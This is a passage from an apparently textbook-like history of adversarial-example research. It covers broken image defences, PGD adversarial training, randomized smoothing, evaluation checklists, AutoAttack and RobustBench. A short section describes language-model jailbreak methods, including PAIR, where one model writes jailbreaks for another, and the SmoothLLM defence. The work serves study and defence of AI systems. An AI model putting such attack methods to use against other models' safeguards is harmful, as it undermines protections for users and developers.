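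The designers of two defences objected that the study held them to claims they had not made. Those who proposed local intrinsic dimensionality said they had offered it as a way to study adversarial examples, never as a defence. Athalye and colleagues accepted this but kept the method in the study because the original paper had reported that an adaptive attack on the detector never succeeded, which suggested that the detector was hard to evade. The detector passed 97% of high-confidence adversarial examples as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it.

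The designers of the input transformations had a stronger objection, that their defence might hold up better if the attacker did not know exactly how it rebuilt images from patches. Their original paper had also called the attacker's lack of access to the random choices "particularly crucial". Athalye and colleagues gave the attacker only the probabilities behind those choices, not the choices themselves, so the second point does not answer the attack. The first might, but they recorded it without testing an attacker who lacked that knowledge. They said any threat model worth considering should at least let the attacker know the model's design and how it was trained, and send it inputs. They also rejected limits on computing time, since making each attack ten times slower does not make a defence more robust.

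Athalye and colleagues won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning that summer. *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018), an August review with almost the same title as their study, noted the award. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) later described 2018 as "a loud year" for attacks and defences. The study changed minds partly because several of the defenders had been careful. Reviewers could fault the 2015 test of distillation for using one existing attack, but the designers of thermometer encoding and of local intrinsic dimensionality had built attacks against their own methods. When those attacks failed, they naturally concluded that the methods worked. Carlini and Wagner could have made the same mistake with the dropout detector if they had stopped after their first attempt. A failed attack by a defence's own designers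 was therefore no longer sufficient evidence that it worked. Outsiders needed to be able to attack it too, but only four of the nine papers had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues wrote.

In slides for their conference talk, Athalye and Carlini (2018) acknowledged that their own findings could also be wrong. They said they had tried to guard against this by reproducing the original results with the original attacks, showing their findings to the designers of each defence and publishing their code.

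## Adversarial training and provable guarantees, from 2017

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues at MIT (2017) developed the adversarial training method that survived the 2018 attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, they started with the property they wanted a network to have and derived the training method from it. The designers of many earlier defences had started with a mechanism, such as distillation or a detector, and then looked for evidence that it worked.

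### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues kept the usual aim of a small average loss, but replaced the loss on each training example with the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the threat model:

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [the maximum over permitted δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, y is the correct label and δ may change each pixel by at most ε. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation outside is the developer's. If the maximum is close to zero for some image, no permitted change can make the network misclassify that image, whatever method the attacker uses.

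Nobody knows how to find this maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which combines the repeated steps of Biggio and colleagues' attack with the sign rule of the fast gradient sign method. PGD starts at a random point within ε of the original image. At each step it moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. It then projects the result back into the allowed range by returning any pixel that has changed by more than ε to that limit.

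For CIFAR-10, ε was 8 of 256 brightness levels, and the attack took seven steps of 2 levels each. The network then trained on the attacked images as if they were ordinary, and the attack began again on the next batch.

The method depends on PGD coming close to the true maximum. The loss has many separate peaks within the permitted region, so a search could easily stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images. The runs ended at many different peaks of almost the same height. The researchers conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. They call this a "concrete security guarantee" in the abstract, which is too strong for a conjecture based on experiments, and they acknowledge in the paper that isolated higher peaks may exist.

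The attack used in training had to be strong. When the allowed perturbation, ε, was large, networks trained against the fast gradient sign method learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD, a failure that the one-step test of 2014 could not have revealed. The networks also had to be large. Small networks that could learn the task with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

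| Accuracy of the adversarially trained network | MNIST (ε = 0.3) | CIFAR-10 (ε = 8 levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, strongest version tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner objective, optimised with PGD | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD images transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

These results lack the warning signs of the broken defences. Longer attacks do more damage than one-step attacks, and attackers with full access do better than those who rely on transfer. Still, the CIFAR-10 network got more than half of the attacked images wrong. Its clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, was also about eight points below the 95.2% that the same design reaches with ordinary training.

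Mądry and colleagues published their code and challenged other researchers to attack both networks. The CIFAR-10 result has held up well. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy, lists 44.04% as the best known figure for the paper's model, less than two percentage points below the original measurement.

### Changes outside the trained bound

The objective covers only the changes the developer chose to permit. The MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply once ε went a little above the 0.3 used in training. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) dropped the limit on each pixel and kept the sum of all the changes small. The resulting images looked only slightly altered but fooled the network, because a few pixels had changed by much more than 0.3.

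Adversarially trained classifiers can also do badly on changes that nobody designed as attacks. In the documentation for RobustBench, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues compare four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary classifier scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and they note that adversarial training helps on average across the common types of image corruption. But high robust accuracy within one bound is poor evidence of how well a classifier will handle other kinds of change.

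### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because every step includes an attack. With the ten-step attack that later became common, each step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Developers can buy more computation, but the loss of accuracy on unaltered images may be harder to avoid. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues measured this loss on CIFAR-10, where their ordinarily trained network scored 92.20% on unaltered images.

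| ε, in brightness levels | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

At 8 levels, training on an equal mix of attacked and unaltered images raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

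Tsipras and colleagues then constructed a task in which the trade-off is unavoidable. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean slightly on the side of the correct class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, with means of +0.03 or −0.03. Each is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it falls on the correct side about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 can move the average from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes a classifier that relies on it wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, because that would require a shift of more than 1.

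A classifier can therefore use the strong feature alone and be right 95% of the time with or without an attack, or it can also use the weak features to do better on ordinary inputs but become vulnerable to attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ on this task has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, so one that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data does not help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

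The arithmetic resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, in which many tiny changes add up, but here the weakness comes from the data, not the network's design. The proof does not show that photographs behave this way. People seem to recognise objects accurately and robustly, which suggests that a better classifier may exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore the fragile features that networks use.

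### Bugs or features

In their 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, several of whom had also written the trade-off paper, argued that real photographs do contain such features, in the form of many faint patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see. Networks use these patterns because training rewards only accuracy, and an attacker can change them without changing what a person sees.

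In the main experiment, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then labeled it as that class. Nearly all of these labels looked wrong to a person. For example, a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary test photographs correctly far more often than chance. The small alterations must therefore have contained information that helps to identify the labeled class. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn the same faint patterns.

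The online journal *Distill* published several responses that year. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network but taught a new network nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are just bugs. Gabriel Goh found that ordinary, visible features could have leaked into one version of the experiment and explained part of its result, but not into a second version. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks saw the finding as one case of a wider problem, that networks rely on superficial patterns and so also fail on images with noise or fog. They urged researchers to look beyond small perturbations.

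After these responses, a limited version of Ilyas and colleagues' claim still holds. Some adversarial examples exploit patterns that are useful for prediction, but the experiment does not show that all of them do. In the survey *A decade of adversarial examples*, Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025) attribute the problem to training. They argue that human vision proves that a correct and robust rule exists, and that current training methods fail to find it because networks and people make decisions differently. This is partly compatible with the features account, in which networks also use patterns that people do not. The disagreement is over whether a network would have to lose some accuracy to recognize images the way people do, and the evidence does not settle it.

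### Randomized smoothing

A network that withstands PGD may still fail against a better attack. Certified defences come with a proof that no permitted change to the input will alter the prediction. By 2019 there were several, but the ones that analysed a network directly did not work on networks large enough for ImageNet. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoided this problem by building a second classifier on top of the network and proving guarantees about the second classifier. Earlier researchers had proposed the technique with weaker guarantees, and Cohen and colleagues worked out the strongest guarantee it can give.

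The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the class that gets the most votes. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning class to a noisy copy with probability p, and p is above one half, then the same class wins for every image closer to the original than

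R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Distance is again the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud around the image, with 90% of the cloud in the region where the network chooses the winning class. When an attacker shifts the image, the cloud moves with it. The winning class loses votes fastest if its region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With 90% of the cloud on the near side, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64. A shift of 0.64 puts the centre on the boundary and splits the vote evenly, so any smaller shift leaves the winning class with a majority. Cohen and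 colleagues proved that no other shape is worse for the defender, so the guarantee holds for any network. σ and p alone cannot justify a larger radius.

Athalye and colleagues broke random defences by averaging over the random choices. Smoothing did not fail in the same way because the smoothed classifier is itself an average, and the proof holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how much computation the attacker has.

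Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the winning class, then on another 100,000 to find a value that p almost certainly exceeds. In the worked case, this lower estimate has to be 0.9, so slightly more than 90% of the copies must agree. The procedure took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and had at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Predictions without a certificate needed about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

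| Radius (ImageNet) | Correct and certified at this radius | Clean accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A distance of 0.64 allows an attacker to change a single colour value by 163 of 255 levels, or 100 values by 16 levels each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the same distance changes each value by less than half a level. The usual per-pixel bound for ImageNet, 4 levels, allows a total distance of about 6.1, nearly ten times as much.

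The certificate guarantees that the label will not change within the radius, not that it is correct, so a misclassified image can have a certificate too. It does not cover rotations or other changes that go beyond the radius. The guarantee is incomplete even within the radius, because the practical version abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker may be able to make it abstain often without changing the winning label.

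### Larger models and generated data

Most of the later progress on CIFAR-10 came from adversarial training with larger networks and more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers added millions more from image generators. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench, with ε at 8 levels, rose from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model to 65.87% for a model from 2020 and 70.69% for one from 2023 that used 50 million generated images.

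In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained hundreds of models to learn how robustness depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. They found that the previous best model had been too large for its training data. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained for longer with the same total compute, scored about one point higher. Their largest model used 300 million generated images and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

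That is still the record. RobustBench ranked the model first in April 2026, and so did *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published that June. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead names a modified version of the same network as the most robust, at 75.28%, a figure from RobustBench's standard set of attacks. RobustBench ranks the modified version second, at 73.10%, because an attack using the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018 fooled it more often than the standard set did.

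The extra data also seems to have reduced the loss of clean accuracy, though by how much depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The record model is about one point below the ordinary network RobustBench lists for reference, which scores 94.78%. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5%, and found an average gap of 12 points, or 5.9 for the ten most robust. The average gap was 7.6 points when he compared them with ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

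Bartoldson and colleagues do not expect scale alone to make models fully robust. Their fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. These estimates extrapolate far beyond their own training runs, the largest of which used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the exact figures are highly uncertain.

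They also found a reason for the ceiling in the attacked images themselves, rather than in the networks. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had misclassified, and often could not identify them either. Assuming people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the object in the label, and some clearly showed something else. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. Three colleagues are a very small sample, but the result weakens Trusov and colleagues' premise that such changes do not affect human perception. It also suggests that a limit of 8 levels per pixel is an imperfect way to define a change that should not matter, even for the small photographs on which researchers have used it for years.

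### Why the methods do not carry over to text

Adversarial training and smoothing both need a region around each input in which the right answer stays the same, and no measure of distance reliably defines that region for text. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a request for dangerous instructions can be reworded completely and keep its meaning. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore allow some changes that should alter the answer and exclude many attacks. Someone writing a jailbreak also has no original prompt to stay close to.

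These methods are also technically hard to apply to language models. PGD changes each pixel by a small amount, but words are discrete, so an attack on text has to search among separate alternatives. Smoothing needs a vote over a fixed set of classes, but a chatbot can give countless acceptable answers.

Researchers can adapt parts of both methods to language models. A developer can train a chatbot on jailbreaks that testers have found, but this no longer approximates training on the worst case in a defined set of inputs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. This can disrupt an attack that depends on an exact string of characters. The same thesis describes PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another in ordinary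 language, and these prompts can keep their meaning when a few characters change.

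## Rules and benchmarks for testing a defence, from 2018

A measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the defence, and a weak attack makes any defence look good. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explained that this is worse than the usual uncertainty of a test, because chance can push a classifier's measured error on held-out examples up or down, while its measured error under attack can only be too low. They called the gap between the true error and the measured one "obscurity". A defence can score well by increasing its obscurity without removing any adversarial examples.

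Uesato and colleagues' most striking case was the winner of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. This defence used a second network to clean up each picture before it reached an image classifier, and it had done well against more than 100 attacks by competitors who had no access to it. Its designers had also tested it with images built to fool the classifier alone. When Uesato and colleagues repeated this test on ImageNet, allowing changes of 2 brightness levels per pixel, the defence still got 75% of the images right. They then ran PGD on the cleaning network and the classifier together, as if they were one network. Accuracy fell to 0%, which showed that the defence's success in the competition did not extend to attackers who knew how it worked.

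To test defences that block the gradient, Uesato and colleagues used an attack that estimates it. The attack nudges all the pixels in random directions, compares the classifier's scores for opposite nudges, and averages many comparisons to find a direction likely to cause a misclassification. It reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to less than 10%. Against an adversarially trained network, it did worse than PGD, leaving accuracy at 51% rather than 47%. The attack succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. These results are what one would expect if the network's gradients were reliable.

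### The 2019 checklist

In February 2019, nine researchers who had built or broken many of the best-known defences published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist that others could help revise (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). They included an item only if they knew of several failed evaluations in which it would have revealed the flaw.

The most serious items concern what designers claim for a defence. They should state a precise threat model, because otherwise no experiment can contradict the claim. An attack that exceeds the limits the defence was designed for does not count as breaking it. The designers should attack the complete defence themselves, assuming the attacker knows how it works. They should also release their code and trained models so that others can test the defence without rebuilding it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had spent five times as long rebuilding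 the ICLR 2018 defences as testing them. Designers should also report accuracy on unaltered inputs, including how many of these the defence rejects, because a classifier can avoid being fooled by rejecting every input.

Many of the other items are ways to test the attack.

| What should happen | Likely error if it does not |
|---|---|
| Attacks with many steps succeed more often than one-step attacks | The longer attack is faulty, or the gradient is misleading it |
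| Success rises as the perturbation bound grows, and reaches 100% without a bound | The attack does not work properly |
| Attacks with full access beat gradient-free and transferred attacks | The defence is masking its gradient |
| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | The attack stopped too early |
| The attack beats thousands of random changes of the same size | The attack is missing adversarial examples that are easy to find |
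| An attack on a randomised defence succeeds once the random choices are fixed | The attack has a fault unrelated to the randomness |
| A newly invented attack breaks defences already known to be weak | The new attack may not work on anything |

The check on the perturbation bound works because an attacker who may change every pixel by half its range can turn any picture plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. If accuracy at that bound is better than guessing, the attack has failed. The comparison with transferred attacks would have exposed the weakness of thermometer encoding.

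Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to follow the list mechanically. A useless defence could pass every check, and the paper by Mądry and colleagues, whose defence was among the strongest known, did not meet them all. Carlini and colleagues also corrected a misunderstanding of Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors. That study had included an attacker unaware of the detector only to show that some detectors failed even then. Carlini and Wagner regretted not having made this clear, and asked others not to cite the study as support for testing against unaware attackers.

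### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Researchers quickly adopted the main rule, which was to test defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. To check the quality of the tests, they attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. At least three of the thirteen papers contained no analysis of adaptive attacks, so "nearly all" slightly overstates the share in this group. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences with existing techniques.

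One of the thirteen, Ensemble Diversity, trained several networks together and rewarded them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, in the hope that no small change would fool them all. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.01 per pixel. They ran many attacks, but several were nearly identical and took only ten steps. The ensemble also appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network at a bound of 0.02, which was suspicious. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the attack's step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and three attempts per image brought it to 7%. For the remaining images they used an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified picture and works back towards the original. After a few repetitions, accuracy was 0%. The designers would have caught the original error if they had doubled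 the number of steps, as the checklist recommends.

The Odds are Odd describes a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how much the class scores change. An ordinary image's scores change little. Routine checks would not have been enough to test this detector. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples, and they had tried an adaptive attack that combined PGD with averaging over random choices, which had beaten earlier randomised defences.

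Tramèr and colleagues found that the detector was responding to two different peculiarities of attacked images. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest successful change, so its images lie just across the boundary between classes, and a little noise moves them back. PGD makes the loss as high as it can, so the classifier is abnormally confident in its images. Averaging over the noise made the PGD images resistant to it, but the classifier was still overconfident in them. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until the classifier's scores for the two matched. The resulting images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When the researchers averaged this new objective over the noise as well, the detector caught none, so it flagged attacked images less often than normal ones.

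A third defence used a set of adversarially trained detectors, one for each class. Its designers seemed to Tramèr and colleagues to have done everything right except for one flaw in their adaptive attack. The attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, when it only needed to fool the detector for the class that the classifier had chosen. Correcting this flaw reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

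Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could replace this kind of work. For any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. For example, rounding a network's final scores very finely reduces the gradient to zero almost everywhere, which defeats a simple gradient attack. The network remains about as easy to fool as before. The team also asked researchers not to treat its own thirteen attacks as templates.

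This argument applies to any fixed attack, but it does not rule out a program that studies each defence and writes a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language-model agents can do this for published image defences. The task can be scored automatically, because accuracy on the altered images shows whether the attack worked.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020) noticed that even papers that tried to follow the checklist could overestimate robustness. They blamed the need to tune attacks separately for each defence. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose.

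Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with steps of twice the perturbation bound and check their progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving, the attack halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. One version maximises the usual training loss. The other is based on

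−(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

which becomes positive when the classifier gives a wrong label. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so inflated scores like those of distilled networks do not flatten it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient at all. It tries random changes and keeps those that help.

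AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. Suppose a classifier gets all 100 test images right, one attack breaks 40 of them, another breaks 60, and together they break 75. Neither attack breaks the other 25, so the best estimate of robust accuracy is 25%. Reporting the stronger attack alone would give 40%, and averaging the two would give 50%. Carlini and colleagues had also recommended this image-by-image count in the 2019 checklist, though they observed that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result.

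Three of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested show when the combination matters.

| Accuracy under attack | Mądry and colleagues' network | A network with very large scores | k-Winners Take All |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the usual loss | 44.75% | 79.67% | 39.99% |
| PGD on the score ratio | 44.28% | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 40.73% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 47.99% | 20.44% |
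| All four combined | 44.04% | 40.22% | 18.50% |
| Originally reported | 47.04% | 43.17% | 52.4% |

The three gradient attacks give nearly the same result on the first network. On the second, the gradient of the usual loss vanishes, and PGD hardly works unless it is given a different loss. k-Winners Take All keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the output jump. Its designers intended this to make the gradient useless. Against this defence, FAB breaks none of the images that the network classified correctly, and the attack that uses no gradients does best.

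Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and found a lower robust accuracy than reported for 48 of them. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight, and the robust accuracy of a digit classifier fell from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the model's designers had obtained with an attack that needed far more computation. Several defences claimed to have record robustness were weaker than Mądry and colleagues' network from 2017. The sample may make the field's defences look stronger than they were, because some authors did not reply or could not supply their models.

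Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It can overestimate a defence's robustness, as it did with k-Winners Take All. AutoAttack reduced that defence's accuracy to 18.50%, as the table shows, which was already far below its designers' claim. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, which smoothed out jumps in the model's output.

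### RobustBench

Before RobustBench, two projects had tried to rank defences. RobustML collected claims of robustness and relied on outsiders to test them, but too few did. DEEPSEC ran many attacks against many defences but averaged the results instead of taking the worst case. Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench to avoid both problems by running AutoAttack on every entry and inviting stronger attacks afterwards.

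A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, so that the organisers can run the test themselves. They accept results without the model only temporarily, and mark them as unverified. RobustBench also excludes three kinds of defence:

- classifiers whose gradient is generally zero, for example because they round their inputs;
- classifiers that make random choices when they process an image;
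- classifiers that run an optimisation loop before giving an answer.

These restrictions match the main causes of obfuscated gradients in defences presented at ICLR 2018. Croce and colleagues argue that the excluded defences usually make attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust, and that each needs an attack designed by hand. They preferred a reliable ranking to one open to everybody, and promised to lift the restrictions if a standard test for these defences appeared. A drawback is that the ranking also leaves out randomised smoothing, whose guarantee does not depend on any attack.

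AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, since an attack without gradients should barely lower it further. The organisers added this warning because of k-Winners Take All, whose accuracy they had reduced from 18.50% to 7.40% by running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one. Anyone may submit a stronger attack on any entry, and a separate column gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached. A variant of the record CIFAR-10 network lost first place because of such a submission.

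*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) calls such safeguards too limited because automated benchmarks mostly apply their attacks blindly, with few ways to detect that an attack has failed. It proposes measurements that diagnose the known causes of failure. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) instead automates the choice of attacks to combine, using AutoAttack's components as building blocks. With either approach, someone still has to think about an unfamiliar defence.

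### Benefits and costs of a common standard

Before RobustBench, readers could rarely compare two defences, because their designers had tested them with different attacks and settings. RobustBench made it easy to see that the best entries were all variants of adversarial training. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), a doctoral thesis, credits the guidelines of Tramèr and colleagues with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that gain attention. AutoAttack probably helped too, since a reviewer can ask for it without designing a new attack.

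Benchmarks also narrowed what researchers tested. Of the 127 leaderboard entries that Croce and colleagues counted, 63 concerned a single threat model, changes of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel on CIFAR-10. ImageNet had six entries for per-pixel changes. On Mądry and colleagues' network, the results of the two best attacks differed by 0.03 percentage points, which is too little to matter in practice.

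*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the 8-level limit is unrealistically generous to the attacker, because simple detectors recognise nearly all the resulting images. This objection is weaker than it looks, because AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, and Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that detectors do much worse against attacks that are. The paper also finds that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution increases, which is a better reason to doubt that CIFAR-10 rankings carry over to larger images.

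Carlini and colleagues defended small perturbation bounds in 2019. They accepted that these do not match real threats, but argued that a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. That is right as long as the real attacker can make those tiny changes, which someone holding a printed sign in front of a camera may not be able to do. A classifier that withstands tiny changes may still fail against other attacks, and Croce and colleagues say that a good score on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in real use. As *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes, adversarial training still does not carry over from one threat model to another. Scores on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have therefore risen for years with much less progress against other kinds of attack.

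### Who tests defences, and why designers under-test

A small group of researchers did much of the work of breaking defences. Nicholas Carlini took part in the studies of defensive distillation, the ten detectors, the ICLR 2018 defences and the thirteen defences of 2020, and was the first author of the checklist. Such work could earn considerable credit, and the study of the ICLR 2018 defences won a best paper award, but few researchers took it up. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one aimed to re-test earlier ones.

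The designers of a defence have the best access to it but the least reason to break it, because a successful attack ruins the result they hoped to publish. A failed attack alone also doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack was faulty. Carlini and colleagues were more concerned about self-deception than dishonesty. After months of work on a defence, its designers can easily believe it works, especially once the standard attacks have failed, and they then have to change their frame of mind completely and try to prove themselves wrong. Athalye and colleagues had also set a rule that designers who repair a defence after a successful attack must test the repaired version with a new attack aimed at it, much as a developer needs fresh test data after adjusting a model to the old data.

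In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues blame the field's priorities more broadly. They argue that researchers neglected careful evaluation in pursuit of better benchmark numbers, and that others often showed that the resulting defences were weak by using standard attacks that were already available. This description fits Ensemble Diversity well but not The Odds are Odd, whose designers had tried a suitable technique and applied it to the wrong objective.

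Tramèr and colleagues thought attackers were partly responsible too. Papers that broke defences usually presented only the attack that finally worked, leaving out how the researchers found it and what they had tried first. Designers then copied the finished attack and ran it on defences it did not suit. The 2020 study therefore recorded the team's first guesses and failed attempts, and added exercises for the reader. The team wrote to the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing. Twelve groups replied, and all confirmed the results.

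Designers had become more open by then, and all thirteen groups released their code or supplied it on request, a clear improvement on the ICLR 2018 defences. Evidence about later years is patchier. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes adaptive testing as a convention that researchers were quickly adopting. But some later studies deliberately chose weaker attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many qualities of image classifiers, relies mainly on the fast gradient sign method and PGD because AutoAttack pushed nearly all the classifiers without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. It also reports the AutoAttack results. Still, if a strong attack defeats nearly all of these classifiers, their ranking under a weaker one may reflect their resistance to that particular attack more than their robustness.

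## How industry and safety researchers received the field before chatbots, 2016–2022

Most companies that used machine learning in these years did little about adversarial examples. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their systems. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, health care, finance and government, so the sample should have been more careful than average. At each organisation, the team spoke to the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security.

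Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine-learning systems against attack. Only five of all 28 organisations surveyed had a working knowledge of the subject, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One analyst, whose main worries were phishing emails and malware, said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Many security analysts assumed that Google and Facebook had already hardened their free machine-learning toolkits against such attacks.

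Kumar and colleagues also asked each organisation which single attack would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose theft of the model and only two chose adversarial examples. The published counts add up to 29, more than the number of organisations surveyed, so at least one is slightly wrong. The team suspected that poisoning ranked high because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016.

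In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about incidents they had experienced. Twenty-four (17.3%) had seen someone get around an AI system or workflow, but only five described something that was clearly an attack on machine learning or resembled one. Three were evasion cases, and in the two involving self-driving vehicles, the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one of the two poisoning cases, workers hired to label training data stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them.

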